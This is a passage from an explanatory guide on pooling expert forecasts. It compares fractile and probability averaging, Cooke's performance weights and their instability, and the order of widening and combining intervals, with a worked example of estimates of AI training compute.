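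Suppose Expert A, from the running example, gives an interval of 10^28 to 10^29 for training compute, and Expert B gives 10^29 to 10^30. Both distributions are bell curves on the log scale.

| Method | Combined 90 percent interval | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average the fractiles on the log scale | 3.2 x 10^28 to 3.2 x 10^29 | 10 |
| Average the probabilities | 1.3 x 10^28 to 7.8 x 10^29 | 60 |

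Both methods give a median of 10^29, but averaging the fractiles ignores the experts' disagreement. The analyst would report 90 percent confidence in the averaged range, while each expert gives it only a 50 percent chance of containing the truth, because it starts at Expert A's median and ends at Expert B's.

The low end of the second range is the value with 5 percent of the combined probability below it. Expert B gives almost no probability to values that low, so essentially all of the 5 percent comes from Expert A, and the low end is Expert A's 10th percentile, 1.3 x 10^28. The high end is Expert B's 90th percentile for the same reason. If the two experts had given identical answers, both methods would have returned them unchanged.

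In 2013, Lichtendahl and two colleagues recommended averaging experts' fractiles rather than their probabilities. If each expert is calibrated, disagreement can make the average of their probabilities too wide. But experts are usually overprecise, and in Cooke's collection their disagreement offsets much of that overprecision. Only about a quarter of the individual experts pass his test at the 5 percent level, while the equal-weight average of the panel's probabilities passes in 55 of the 58 studies he lists.

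Disagreement among experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same trend line, their intervals will be similar, and averaging their probabilities will add almost no width.

### Cooke's performance weights

Instead of giving every expert an equal say, Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to those who did well on the calibration questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets an expert's weight in proportion to

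statistical accuracy × information, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

Statistical accuracy is the probability from the chi-square test. Information measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the length of her 90 percent intervals. The cut-off helps make the weights a proper score in the long run, so that experts do best by stating their real beliefs. The analyst can fix the cut-off in advance, for example at 5 percent, or choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score. The second option often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

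Suppose both compute experts have answered ten calibration questions with intervals from their 5th to their 95th percentiles. Expert A's intervals contained six of the true values, three below her medians and three above. Of the other four, two fell below her intervals and two above, and her statistical accuracy is 0.10. Expert B's intervals contained nine, four below his medians and five above. The other fell below his interval, and his statistical accuracy is 0.68. If their information scores are equal, Expert A gets 13 percent of the weight and Expert B 87 percent, and the combined interval is about 2.6 x 10^28 to 9.5 x 10^29.

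Their information scores can be equal or different depending on whether the analyst measures concentration against a uniform background (even on the plain scale) or a log-uniform one (even on the log scale). Both backgrounds cover the range of the panel's answers plus the usual 10 percent margin.

On a log-uniform background, both compute experts have an information score of 0.55 because their intervals have the same width ratio. On a uniform background that starts at zero, Expert A scores 2.2 and Expert B 0.17, because her interval takes up about 8 percent of the plain scale and his about 82 percent. One version of the model calculates weights separately for each question. With the uniform background, that version would give Expert A two-thirds of the weight on this question despite her much worse record.

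Statistical accuracy is supposed to dominate the weights, and usually does because information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of 3. In this example they differ by a factor of 13. Cooke advises using the log-uniform background whenever people reason in orders of magnitude. Hanea and Nane suggest using it once the answers span four orders of magnitude, but that threshold may be too high, since the answers in this example span only two.

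When Cooke and colleagues tested performance weights on questions they hadn't used to set them, the weighted forecasts had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions. On statistical accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 and equal weights 0.54, against an expected 0.5 for a perfect forecaster. An analyst whose main worry is overprecision may therefore prefer equal weights, especially if the panel has no expert with a convincing record. (These tests often had only two or three questions left for checking, so they can't detect modest overprecision.)

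The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets.

### How far off the combined forecasts are

The choice of method affects the central forecast as well as the interval. Cooke compares the average errors of three methods in the same 49 panels, expressing each error as a multiple of the true value.

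| Central forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 1,472 times the true value |
| Median of the equal-weight combination | 3.8 times |
| Median of the performance-weight combination | 2.2 times |

A few enormous errors produce most of the first figure. In the earlier example, where nine experts answer 1 and a tenth answers a billion, the median of their combined probabilities would still be close to 1. But the tenth expert's answer carries 10 percent of the combined probability, so the upper end of the combined interval, the 95th percentile, is about a billion. The analyst should ask that expert about units and reasoning before including the answer.

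For a typical question, the choice matters much less. Using geometric averages, which a few huge errors can't dominate, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the equal-weight combination and 1.65 times the error from performance weights. Equal weights therefore reduced the error by 32 percent and performance weights by 39 percent. Cooke and colleagues report reductions of 46 and 65 percent, but those figures are how much larger the error from averaging medians was.

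The comparison also uses ordinary averages of the medians. On a log scale, the average of nine answers of 1 and one answer of a billion is about 8. An analyst who needs only a central forecast for a quantity like training compute might therefore avoid most of the worst errors by averaging the medians on the log scale, though this would not give her an interval.

### Combine first, then widen

An analyst who both widens and combines intervals has to choose which to do first. If she widens the intervals of Experts A and B by a factor of 2.4 and then averages their probabilities, the combined interval runs from 3.4 x 10^27 to 2.9 x 10^30, a width ratio of about 860, compared with 60 without the widening. Some of the extra width may correct for narrow intervals twice, because the experts' disagreement had already widened the combined interval.

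It is safer to combine the panel's answers to the calibration questions first, then check how often the combined 90 percent intervals contain the truth. If they contain it about 90 percent of the time, the forecast needs no further widening, even if every panel member is overprecise. If they still contain it only 70 percent of the time, widening the forecast by a factor of 1.6 is enough, assuming a bell curve, and the combined compute interval becomes about 3.9 x 10^27 to 2.6 x 10^30.
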